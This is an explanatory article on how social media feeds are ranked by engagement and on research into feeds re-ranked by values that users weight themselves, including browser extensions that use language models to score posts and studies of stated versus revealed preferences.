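# Social media feeds ranked by values that users choose: how they work and whether people are more satisfied with them

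## Engagement ranking and the alternative of weights set by users

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening a service such as Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter). There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the service selects some and orders them. Most large services use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that this particular user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Researchers, and lately a few product teams, have built an alternative in which users state how much they want of certain kinds of content, such as humour, posts about personal achievements or informative material, and software re-orders the feed to match. Many of these tools are browser extensions, and much of the research on them uses X.

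Advertisers pay social media companies for users' attention. Companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those figures measure the attention they have to sell, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out.

### How a modern feed comes together

When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, its engineering post described a pipeline with three main stages, which NBC New York summarized as fetching the best posts from several sources, ranking them with a machine-learning model, and then applying rules and filters. The names and details vary by platform. X has since rewritten its system, but it still follows this outline.

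The platform first collects the inventory, which is the set of posts available to be ranked at a given moment. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) describes this step as cutting potentially millions of items to about 500. On services built around following people, the candidates are mostly what those people have posted since the user's last visit, plus some high-ranking posts the user hasn't seen yet. X also includes posts from strangers. According to the documentation published with its code (X, 2026), a similarity search finds posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before, so past engagement shapes the inventory before ranking starts.

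Next comes scoring. For every candidate, X's model estimates the probability of each of a range of actions. The May 2026 documentation names fifteen, from liking and replying to blocking the author. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one number:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

X gives positive weights to actions it treats as good signs and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The company added the working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose writer examined the code with the help of AI, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The post is weak evidence, but its figure for copying a link, 40 times the weight of a like, also appears in Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report.

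A hypothetical post that a user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01, or 0.15. A more argumentative post, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.225 and ranks higher. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the user will report the argumentative post, its score drops by 0.234, to just below zero. Because the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, JOPR rejects the popular claim that a single report cancels 468 likes.

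The last stage adjusts the mix of posts. According to the blog, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones never keep less than 25%, so one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts that the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. Filters then remove spam, violent material and deleted posts. About 35 of the few thousand candidates reach the user.

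In this system, a model learns the probabilities, but people at the company choose and revise the weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed that platforms change such weights often; Twitter had already updated its published file once when the piece appeared. X said its August release was meant partly to let people find out "why they see particular content" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*), but publication alone gives users nothing to adjust. They usually influence their feeds indirectly, by muting an account or pressing "not interested", which carried a lot of weight in the 2023 formula. Some also like posts they have no interest in, hoping to crowd out the ones they dislike, according to earlier interviews and surveys cited in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking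 Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026).

### Value-weighted ranking

Like engagement ranking, value-weighted ranking scores each post with a weighted sum, but it uses how strongly the post expresses each value instead of the chance of a like. A classifier, which is a model that reads posts, scores each post for each value, and that score is multiplied by the value's weight. In the version discussed here, the user sets the weights, usually from −1 to 1, with negative numbers meaning "less of this".

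In this field, "value" is used loosely to mean any quality of a post that a user may want more or less of, from broad ideals such as tolerance to content qualities such as humour. The quality must be one that a single post can show. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) left "Diversity of Content" out of their list of values in *Alexandria* because diversity is a property of a whole feed.

If a user sets humour to 1 and achievement to −0.5, the tool moves jokes up the feed and announcements of job promotions and prizes down. The announcements stay in the feed, and the user can still reach them by scrolling far enough.

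Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that ranking by engagement already favours some values over others, in particular short-term, individual ones such as enjoyment and novelty. Setting weights therefore lets users change which values a feed favours. Clicks also do not reliably match what users want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them.

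People confuse several other arrangements with value-weighted ranking. One is the chronological feed, which X and Instagram both offer. It sorts posts by time instead of predicted engagement and applies no other preference, so a user who wants more humour gets only as much as people happened to post recently.

Topic filters remove posts by subject. X, for example, removes any post containing one of the user's muted words before it scores the rest. Someone who mutes "election" therefore loses jokes about the election as well as rants. A negative weight on hostility would lower the ranking of rants about any subject without lowering the jokes.

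Content moderation can look like ranking by weights that users set, because a platform may rank a post that breaks its rules lower instead of deleting it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI describes both outcomes for posts that a moderation filter catches. But the platform writes those rules and applies them whether or not a particular reader minds the post.

Ranking by values that users weight themselves is easily confused with ranking by values that somebody else has weighted. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of the second kind, which re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people over ten days before the 2024 US presidential election. A language model scored political posts for anti-democratic content, and the tool moved those posts up or down according to the group to which the researchers had assigned each participant. Because participants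 had no say in the ranking, such an experiment can show how a changed feed affects people's moods and opinions, but not whether they like choosing for themselves or would choose well. Kolluri and colleagues criticize most earlier work in the area for handling one value at a time, at the discretion of researchers or platforms, "with no input from end-users".

### Why the research runs on browser extensions

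A platform could build value weights into its own feed. Outside researchers seldom have that access, so they reorder the feed in the user's browser with an extension, which does not require the platform's agreement. The extension intercepts each batch of posts the site sends, has the posts scored, and passes them to the page in a new order. The participant installs the extension, accepts its permissions and continues using the site.

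The main advantage of a browser extension is realism, because the posts come from the participant's own feed and the reply button works. The alternative is a mock social network built for the experiment, where every participant can see identical posts. This helps in detecting small effects, but Piccardi and colleagues list several drawbacks: the interface is unfamiliar, the posts are of a kind that participants would not normally see, and people may behave differently because they know they are being studied.

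An extension can normally rerank only the posts that the platform has already selected for the user. This hardly affects down-ranking, since the unwanted posts are already in the feed. Up-ranking is harder. If the platform selected posts for engagement and included few quiet, informative ones, a weight of 1 on informative material can move up only those few. Researchers can fetch more posts by simulating scrolling, or insert posts from elsewhere, but both take extra engineering. The method also works only on the web version of a site, so it doesn't change the feed in a phone app.

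When users of an extension notice little difference in their feeds, the idea of value weights may be flawed, or the extension may have had too few suitable posts to move.

### From Gobo to language models

An early version of the idea was Gobo, a website that the MIT Media Lab launched in November 2017 to let people filter their own feeds. In *Who filters your news*, Zuckerman (2017) explained the motive. An advertiser could pay to reach women of colour aged 40 to 60 in Seattle, but an ordinary user could not choose to read what those women wrote. Gobo's users linked their Twitter and Facebook accounts and moved sliders for qualities such as seriousness and rudeness. *Gobo*, a 2019 conference paper by Bhargava, Chung and colleagues, describes how this worked. Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a piece of text is, rated each post for rudeness. Gobo then collapsed the posts that fell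 outside the user's setting and labelled each with the rule that had hidden it. A politics control added posts from accounts on the American left, right or centre that the user did not follow.

Gobo hid and added posts but did not sort them by a weighted score, so it was a precursor to value-weighted ranking rather than an early example. Posts from Twitter appeared about three hours late, and Facebook allowed access only to public pages, so friends' posts were missing. About 7,000 people had registered by 2019. When the project moved to the University of Massachusetts, the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure acknowledged in *Gobo.social* (2022) that the old version had been "slow and sometimes hard to use" and announced that it would go offline during the move.

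Gobo had a more basic limit in its menu of rules. Its builders relied on off-the-shelf classifiers, and by 2019 they had eight rules, one of which dealt with news of the coming US election. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, eased this limit because a written definition of a value can now replace a purpose-built classifier. Kolluri and colleagues drew 78 values from six published lists, three from psychology and three from studies of social media and recommender systems. Users of their extension, Alexandria, can turn each value up or down on X. Zuckerman had hoped in 2017 that Gobo would one day run entirely in the browser, and Alexandria comes close to that. The idea reached the public again in September 2026, when *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduced MySky, an adjustable feed open to anyone with an account on the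 social network Bluesky.

### Four things a study might measure

Bhargava and colleagues also surveyed Gobo's users. About 65% of the complaints that 137 of them made about social media feeds concerned a lack of control. That share is probably higher than it would be among social media users in general, because the respondents had all signed up for a tool that promised control. The survey shows that these people wanted control, but not whether they liked the posts they got once they had it.

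Studies of user-set weights report four kinds of result, and writers often cite one as if it were another. Satisfaction with control is how content people are with their power to adjust the feed, and a questionnaire after a short trial is enough to measure it. Recognisability is the share of blind comparisons in which a user correctly picks the feed ranked by the chosen values; guessing would get half of them right. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who ran two experiments of this kind, treat recognisability as a necessary condition, because if people cannot tell which feed follows their settings, the settings may have been lost in noise. Passing this test shows that the ranking works, but not that anyone enjoys the result. Preference for the feed means that people would rather have the re-ranked posts than the ones they had before, and a study has to ask about the posts themselves to measure it.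 Lasting benefit means being better off after weeks of use, in mood or in how people feel about the time they spend. To detect it, researchers need a comparison group without the tool, since moods also shift with the news and the season.

A hypothetical user sets humour to the maximum and political anger to the minimum. She enjoys having the sliders and rates the tool highly. When a researcher shows her two unlabelled versions of her feed, she recognises hers at once because it is full of jokes. Asked which she would keep, she chooses the other, because the jokes have crowded out her friends' news. She agrees to use the humorous feed for six weeks anyway. Afterwards, she still misses the news from her friends, but she is sleeping better.

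## Whether people want what they click on

User-set weights make sense only if what people say they want is a better guide than what they click. What people say they want, in a survey or on a settings page, is their stated preference. Engagement ranking relies on their revealed preference, which is what their clicks and viewing time suggest they want.

Clicks and viewing time are hard to interpret. In the philosophical essay *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a user who scrolls past one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. The user may enjoy such videos and want more. But the video may also have caught their attention even though they hate it or think it a waste of time, or they may have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking. A system that ranks by viewing time treats all these cases alike and shows the user more such videos.

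The more serious worry is that these misreadings mostly favour posts that people find hard to resist but do not value. If so, the errors would add up over thousands of posts instead of cancelling out.

### Two selves sharing one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modeled this worry mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They start with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill. The host cannot tell the two cases apart by how fast the food disappears.

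Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self responds only to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user scrolls on without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to stay only when a post fails to hook the impulsive one. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows about its partner's habits when it does so. Four numbers describe the situation:

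- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that it has had enough, but the user goes on scrolling for as long as every post hooks the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each of those costs W and gives nothing back. Hence:

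welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If welfare would come out negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both figures are zero.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reflective self wants ten posts on average and gains 1 from each. Suppose the platform then chooses increasingly moreish posts and changes nothing else.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self (p) | Average posts per session | Welfare |
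|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, sessions almost double in length and the user loses nine-tenths of the benefit. Just past the fourth row, the user quits. A platform that tracked only session length would appear to be succeeding steadily until the user left, and it would not know why. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the point where welfare reaches zero.

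Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If p stayed at 0 and better posts raised q to about 0.947, sessions would again average 19 posts, but welfare would be 19 instead of 1. Moreishness isn't always bad either, because gripping posts are often more valuable too. If v rose with p in this example, as 2 + 0.4p, welfare would rise from 10 to 11 as p increased to 0.5, then fall.

In this model, the problem arises even though the platform is trying to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser extension that re-ranked posts by the user's past activity would have the same problem. To avoid it, the extension would need information beyond the user's behaviour, which could come from weights that users set themselves.

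The model does not show that this source is reliable. It assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and it does not specify which self fills in the settings page. A later model, in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), separates temptation from "enrichment" but allows enrichment to mean stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else the user cares about, and these can differ. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines "considered" preferences as the choices people would make with enough information, better options and enough self-control. The position of a slider is evidence of such a preference, but a user can set it without enough information or in a bad mood.

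### What users think of the posts they get

People's stated interests predict what they click on, but only loosely. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 585 people listed their interests and then chose posts from Reddit's r/popular page. An interest in a post's topic raised the odds of choosing it by about 40%, which would raise a 20% chance of selection to 26%. A feed built on stated interests could therefore look quite different from one built on clicks.

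Milli and colleagues measured the difference on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 survey responses. A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked timeline while a cover hid them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

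In a supplement to the audit, posts from the engagement timeline averaged 0.526 and chronological ones 0.507, a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations in favour of the algorithm. But political posts chosen by the algorithm averaged 0.465 and chronological ones 0.519, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in favour of the chronological timeline. The political posts that the algorithm chose were also much angrier.

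Overall, people liked the posts that engagement ranking gave them slightly better than the latest posts from accounts they followed, so these figures do not show that they dislike engagement ranking. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement timeline kept people on the site longer, but the audit suggests that they approved of its posts hardly any more. For political posts, their approval was lower with engagement ranking.

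Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the answers. Of the roughly 20 posts that each participant had rated, they kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement timeline, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, was less partisan and less hostile, and made readers happier.

As a side effect, the new timeline showed fewer posts from the reader's political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the new timeline and the engagement timeline. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, readers got far fewer hostile posts without seeing more of their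 own side. Weights for values might help in the same way. A user who turns down hostility in general should see less of it from both sides, whereas someone rating individual posts can excuse insults they agree with.

In earlier research on Facebook, by contrast, engagement ranking favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, in which case asking them what they want will not remove the political bias.

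The third timeline was exploratory, and no participant used it as a feed. About half of the posts in its small pool came from the engagement algorithm, which may have left few civil posts from political opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked about people's values instead of individual posts, using a standard psychological list of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model scored how strongly posts expressed each value. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the feed, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

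Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values moderately well (0.30). When the algorithm chose among those posts, it amplified values slightly opposed to the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values in both parties. Replies matched them much less, and for Democrats they went slightly against those values, perhaps because people reply to posts they want to argue with. In Twitter's 2023 code, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users argue with posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more posts like them. They have not tested that explanation directly, and they have little evidence on replies, since replies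 made up 6.8% of engagement and the researchers had only 961 scored acts of engagement from 149 people. If the explanation is right, a platform could correct part of the problem by giving replies less weight, without asking users anything.

People can also hold a value without wanting to read about it. A nurse who values caring above all else, for example, may open X to follow football. The mismatch Epstein and colleagues measured is therefore weaker evidence about what people want in a feed than the answers to the direct question in the Twitter audit.

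### When people put a feed in order themselves

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18–24 to arrange a whole feed. In an initial survey, each participant spent a minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had shown no such preference in the mock feed.

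In an interview some days later, participants each chose one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. The participants named the values that should guide this person's feed, ranked posts from a set of 15 and removed any they thought did not belong. The interviewer then showed them a version of the feed ordered by how much engagement the posts had received on Facebook.

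Most participants judged their own feed more satisfying and higher in quality than the engagement version, which one called a "war zone". Participants talked most about accuracy and balance between viewpoints, and the posts they placed at the top came from more trustworthy sources. Their rankings resembled the engagement ranking even less than random shuffles did. Unlike the stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit, their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement version. One likely reason is that they were asked to design an ideal feed for somebody else, and people may be more broad-minded when choosing for others.

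Four participants ended up with something close to engagement ranking. Two of them had reasoned as a social media company would, and one explained that the goal was to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational feed but did not know which outlets to trust, so attention-grabbing posts rose to the top. A classifier could identify the posts that such users want.

The study cannot show how common the gap between wishes and clicks is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one, so they excluded four survey-takers who did not, leaving 20 participants who all did. It was also easy to qualify, since a participant needed only to engage with low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or none. An even split of ten coins over eight posts would have given each just 1.25 coins.

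The satisfaction ratings also call for some caution. Participants knew which feed they had made, and people tend to like their own work. The comparison feed was not personalised, so it was a weaker comparison than the feed on a real phone. And an invented person's ideal feed may not be one that the participant would want to read regularly.

### The objection that stated wishes are only aspirations

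A sceptic can accept all these findings and still think that clicks are better evidence of what people want than their stated preferences. If someone asks for science reporting on Sunday but watches celebrity gossip on Monday, the sceptic would say that they really wanted the gossip, and that their request reflected who they would like to be or how they wanted the researcher to see them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more for this reason. If the sceptic is right, the weights users choose would fill their feeds with worthy material and nobody would open them.

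Some of the evidence seems vulnerable to this problem, because people can easily praise accuracy and balance in front of an interviewer. Kim and colleagues used invented people partly to ease that pressure, but this moved the task further from participants' own habits. The Twitter ratings are harder to explain this way, since participants who wanted to look virtuous would probably not have kept so many attacks on their political opponents.

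A better reply is that the wish a person wants others to respect can be an aspiration. Brown draws here on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. Smokers who are trying to quit want a cigarette but also want not to want it, so a friend who keeps offering them cigarettes because they always accept has misunderstood them.

People do sometimes ask for such help. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered participants limits on phone use that were hard to override. With no reward, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that people will constrain their future selves, although participants limited how long they used their phones, not what they saw on them.

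Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested the same idea with content in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They asked 898 people how much they "actually" and how much they "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, they then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by the person's predicted actual preference, by their predicted ideal preference, or at random. The "ideal" model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

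The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it.

| Outcome | Article matched to actual preference | Article matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading, out of 7 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
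| Felt the time was well spent, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again, out of 7 | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked less on what they ideally wanted and enjoyed it less, which supports part of the sceptic's view. But after reading the article, they still endorsed the recommendation, and they were willing to pay slightly more for the service. A designer should therefore follow clicks if enjoyment is the only goal, but has reason to follow what people say they want if it matters whether they think their time was well spent.

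The experiment does not settle the matter, because the same vanity could shape the ratings. People who feel they ought to read about pensions may also feel they ought to call it time well spent. Khambatta and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did, and results from reading one article may not hold for weeks of scrolling.

Platforms can see which users come back, so their experience provides a little evidence here. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding users' survey answers about individual posts to a ranking formula can improve retention. The platforms use those answers alongside engagement data, which still dominates. Their experience supports giving stated preferences some weight, but does not show that surveys should replace clicks.

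People's preferences also change, and some form only when people are asked about them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, therefore distinguish preferences that users can state on demand from "reflective preferences", which they work out over time. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, detects signs of a mismatch and then suggests new preferences or asks about a particular video. In a ten-day trial with only 15 participants, they compared it with a version that left users to specify preferences unprompted. Participants who received prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, and 49.3% of their feed was content they wanted, compared with 20.3%.

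In the prompted group, videos that matched what people said they wanted took up 58.7% of viewing time, more than their share of the feed. This is also evidence against the sceptic's complaint, because people would have skipped these videos if their stated wishes had been mere aspirations. However, Barua and colleagues kept reminding this group of its goals, and the reminders may have changed what people watched as well as what they asked for.

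## How a browser extension re-ranks a feed by chosen values

Kolluri and colleagues built Alexandria, a browser extension that re-ranks X feeds by values that users choose. The ranking arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to define the values, judge how well posts match them and find enough posts worth moving up.

### From X's order to the user's order

The user picks values from Alexandria's library of 78 and moves a slider for each to set a weight between 0.1 and 1 in either direction. Values that the user leaves alone do not affect the ranking.

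When the user opens X, the extension imitates someone scrolling down the "For You" feed before anything appears on the screen. X's server responds by sending more posts than the page needs. It sends about 35 per request, according to Piccardi and colleagues, so about two requests supply the 70 posts that Alexandria collects as its inventory.

The extension passes the posts to the researchers' server, which sends each one separately to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The model receives the post's text and images, along with the name and definition of every value the user has given a weight. It rates how strongly the post expresses each value: 2 for strongly, 1 for weakly, and 0 for not at all or unclear.

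Alexandria multiplies each strength by the user's weight, adds the products and shows the posts from the highest total to the lowest. This takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X to send enough posts. Alexandria repeats the process whenever the user changes a weight or scrolls far enough to need more posts.

Piccardi and colleagues cite research in which delays of about ten seconds often made people give up or turn to another task. In their own experiment on X, the delay averaged about three seconds and occurred once per visit. Only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned it afterwards.

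Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a similar system around the 19 basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours such as achievement and power share a motive, and values on opposite sides, such as achievement and caring, conflict. Because the values are related, the researchers had the model score all 19 together, and they gave it two posts they had scored by hand as examples.

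| | Alexandria | Schwartz system |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 78, from six frameworks | 19, from one theory |
| Strength of a value in a post | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Language model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| Posts available for ranking | About 70 at a time | Up to about 270 |
| Where the user reads the result | On X itself | On an imitation of X, showing the top 20 posts |

### The scoring formula

Both systems use the same formula:

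score = sum of (strength of value in post × user's weight)

Suppose a user of a tool with Alexandria's 0-to-2 scale sets humour to 1, informative material to 0.5 and achievement to −0.5. Five posts arrive:

| Post | Humour | Informative | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A witty explainer | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| An award-winner's research thread | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
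| A photo of someone's lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A promotion notice | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The explainer is half as funny as the joke, but its information adds one point (2 × 0.5), so the two tie. The promotion notice ranks last.

The research thread scores (2 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.5), or 0, the same as the lunch photo. The formula cannot distinguish a post the user has mixed feelings about from one they have no feelings about. Someone who really wants the research and can tolerate a mention of the prize would have to change a weight, which would also move other posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum cannot express preferences that depend on context or a combination of values, such as wanting posts to express caring only when they are about politics. They chose it because it is easy to interpret and because companies already rank posts this way.

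Many posts end up tied at 0. Of the 212,663 posts that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues labelled, 94.4% expressed at least one of Schwartz's values, but any given value was absent from most posts. A user who sets only three weights will probably find much of the feed at exactly 0, so the order of tied posts matters a good deal. The Schwartz system keeps them in the platform's order, so engagement ranking still arranges the middle of the feed. Kolluri and colleagues give no rule for ties in Alexandria, but many sorting routines leave equal items where they were, which would have the same effect. Ties between posts that express the chosen values should be rarer on the 0-to-6 scale, since a mildly funny post might get 2 and a very funny one 6.

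Alexandria also down-ranks posts only within the current batch. If the promotion notice comes last among 70 posts and the user keeps scrolling, the extension fetches and sorts another batch, and that batch's best jokes appear just below the notice.

### When several values measure the same thing

A weighted sum treats every value as a separate reason to show a post, so if two values overlap, it counts their shared quality twice.

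Alexandria's library includes "Knowledge, informativeness", "Knowledgeable People", "Adding factual information" and "Usefulness". A user who mainly wants humour, with some information, might set humour to 1 and each of these four to 0.5. A joke can then score at most 2, while a post that is strong on all four of the others scores 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4. Informative posts therefore rank above jokes, even though the user gave humour the highest weight. This is likely to happen in practice, since trial participants with access to the whole library set weights on almost half of it.

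The Schwartz system has fewer values, but neighbouring values on its circle still tend to appear together. One of the two posts the researchers hand-scored announces a White House programme for research on women's health. They gave it 5 for responsibility, 5 for equality and 4 for caring. If a user sets all three weights to 1, this post scores 14, while a post that expresses only one of these values can score at most 6.

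Whether this is a mistake depends on what the user meant. Someone who sees responsibility, equality and caring as three separate reasons to read a post would want them added together. But a user who thinks of all three as kindness and turns them all up has unknowingly given kindness triple weight. That user could divide one weight among the three sliders, but only after noticing the overlap. Designers could also remove overlapping values from the menu, as Kolluri and colleagues tried to do when they built the library.

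### How 145 values became 78

Kolluri and colleagues started with 145 values from six published frameworks. The psychological ones are Milton Rokeach's survey of guiding principles, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The others cover values for recommender systems, what Reddit users value in their communities, and how people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, respond to posts from tourism organisations. The value "Asking for a better deal" in the library for X comes from the Weibo framework.

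Two researchers independently checked each value against three requirements and then resolved their disagreements. The value had to describe a post's content, which ruled out "Control over your recommender". It had to be visible in a single post. It also could not depend mainly on the reader's taste, as "Personal Preferences" does. This left 111 values.

The researchers then looked for duplicate values. They collected about 480 posts from the feed of each of 100 X users, had the model label them for all 111 values, and calculated how often each pair of values appeared together in a sample. When the correlation between two values was 0.6 or more, on a scale where 1 means that they always rise and fall together, they kept the first and dropped the second, which left 78 values. For example, they dropped "Happiness" and kept "Cheerful".

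| Framework | Original values | Usable in single posts | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's value survey | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Recommender systems | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Reddit communities | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Responses on Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Hofstede's cultural dimensions | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 8 | 8 | 4 |

(The first column adds up to 146, one more than the total in the paper's main text.)

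The 0.6 threshold is a compromise. A lower one would give users a shorter list with less double counting, but it would merge values that some of them want to keep separate. At 0.6, two values that correlate at 0.59 both stay on the list. The correlations also come from the model's own labels, so two values that the model fails to distinguish will look like duplicates even if people see a clear difference.

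The library's 78 values cover X broadly, and fewer than 3% of the posts labelled in this process expressed none of them. But a user with only a handful of active values will still see many posts that match none of those few.

### What the definitions pick out

The model judges posts against written definitions, so a user's weight applies to whatever the definition describes. Kolluri and colleagues removed references to particular platforms but otherwise kept the original wording to stay faithful to the sources, which left some odd definitions. "Adding humor" means using humour in contexts that are not humorous, which arguably excludes a clip of a stand-up comedian. "Spam, Reposts, Bots" is defined as "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content." Taken literally, turning this value down would demote complaints about spam but not the spam itself. The model may well score posts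 by the name instead of the definition, but the user has no way to know.

The library also includes "Accuracy (factuality)", although an appendix lists it as an example of a value the researchers dropped because it requires outside fact-checking. That reason was sound, because a model given only the post can assess whether a claim sounds accurate but often can't determine whether it is true.

A value's definition can be far from what the user has in mind. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imaginary user, Tina, who is tired of seeing people talk about their accomplishments and turns down "Achievement". The finished library has no value with that name. The closest are "A sense of accomplishment", which means making a lasting contribution, and "Ambitious", which means working hard and aspiring to success. Neither means announcing one's own success, which is what bothers Tina.

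The Schwartz system has a value called achievement, defined as success according to social standards. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published some of their model's scores. A post in which an Amazon vice-president explains how they won repeated promotions got 6 for achievement, and a post congratulating the Tesla team on a new computing cluster got 5. If a user gives achievement a weight of −0.5, the first post loses 3 points and the second loses 2.5, so both move down the feed almost equally far. A user who dislikes boasting but enjoys engineering news would want only the first to move down.

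The extension can also leave a post in place that the user would rather not see. A hypothetical post that reads "I made partner, and it wasn't worth what it cost my family" announces a success but rejects achievement as a value. The Schwartz system gives 0 to a post that contradicts a value, so this one would keep its place in the feed of someone who doesn't want to read about promotions.

Because the model works from written definitions, a designer could add one such as "the author announces their own success". This would fit Tina's complaint better, but the system would still not account for who the author is, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues list as a limitation of their labels. This matters because people may be glad to hear about a friend's promotion and bored by a stranger's.

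A user who turns up caring in the hope of a gentler feed could also find distressing posts at the top. In the researchers' other hand-scored example, someone filming in a war zone reports that snipers are shooting civilians carrying white flags. The researchers gave the post 6 for caring, the maximum, presumably because it appeals for concern for the victims. That is a reasonable reading of the definition.

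### How accurate the labels are

To test the model's labels, Kolluri and colleagues randomly chose two values from each framework and 30 posts for each of these 12 values. Five people rated every post on the model's scale, and the researchers treated their rounded average as the right answer. The model's labels matched the raters' on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% for restraint to 100% for biological and physiological needs. The 12 values did not include humour or accomplishment, so the test does not show how well the model recognises them.

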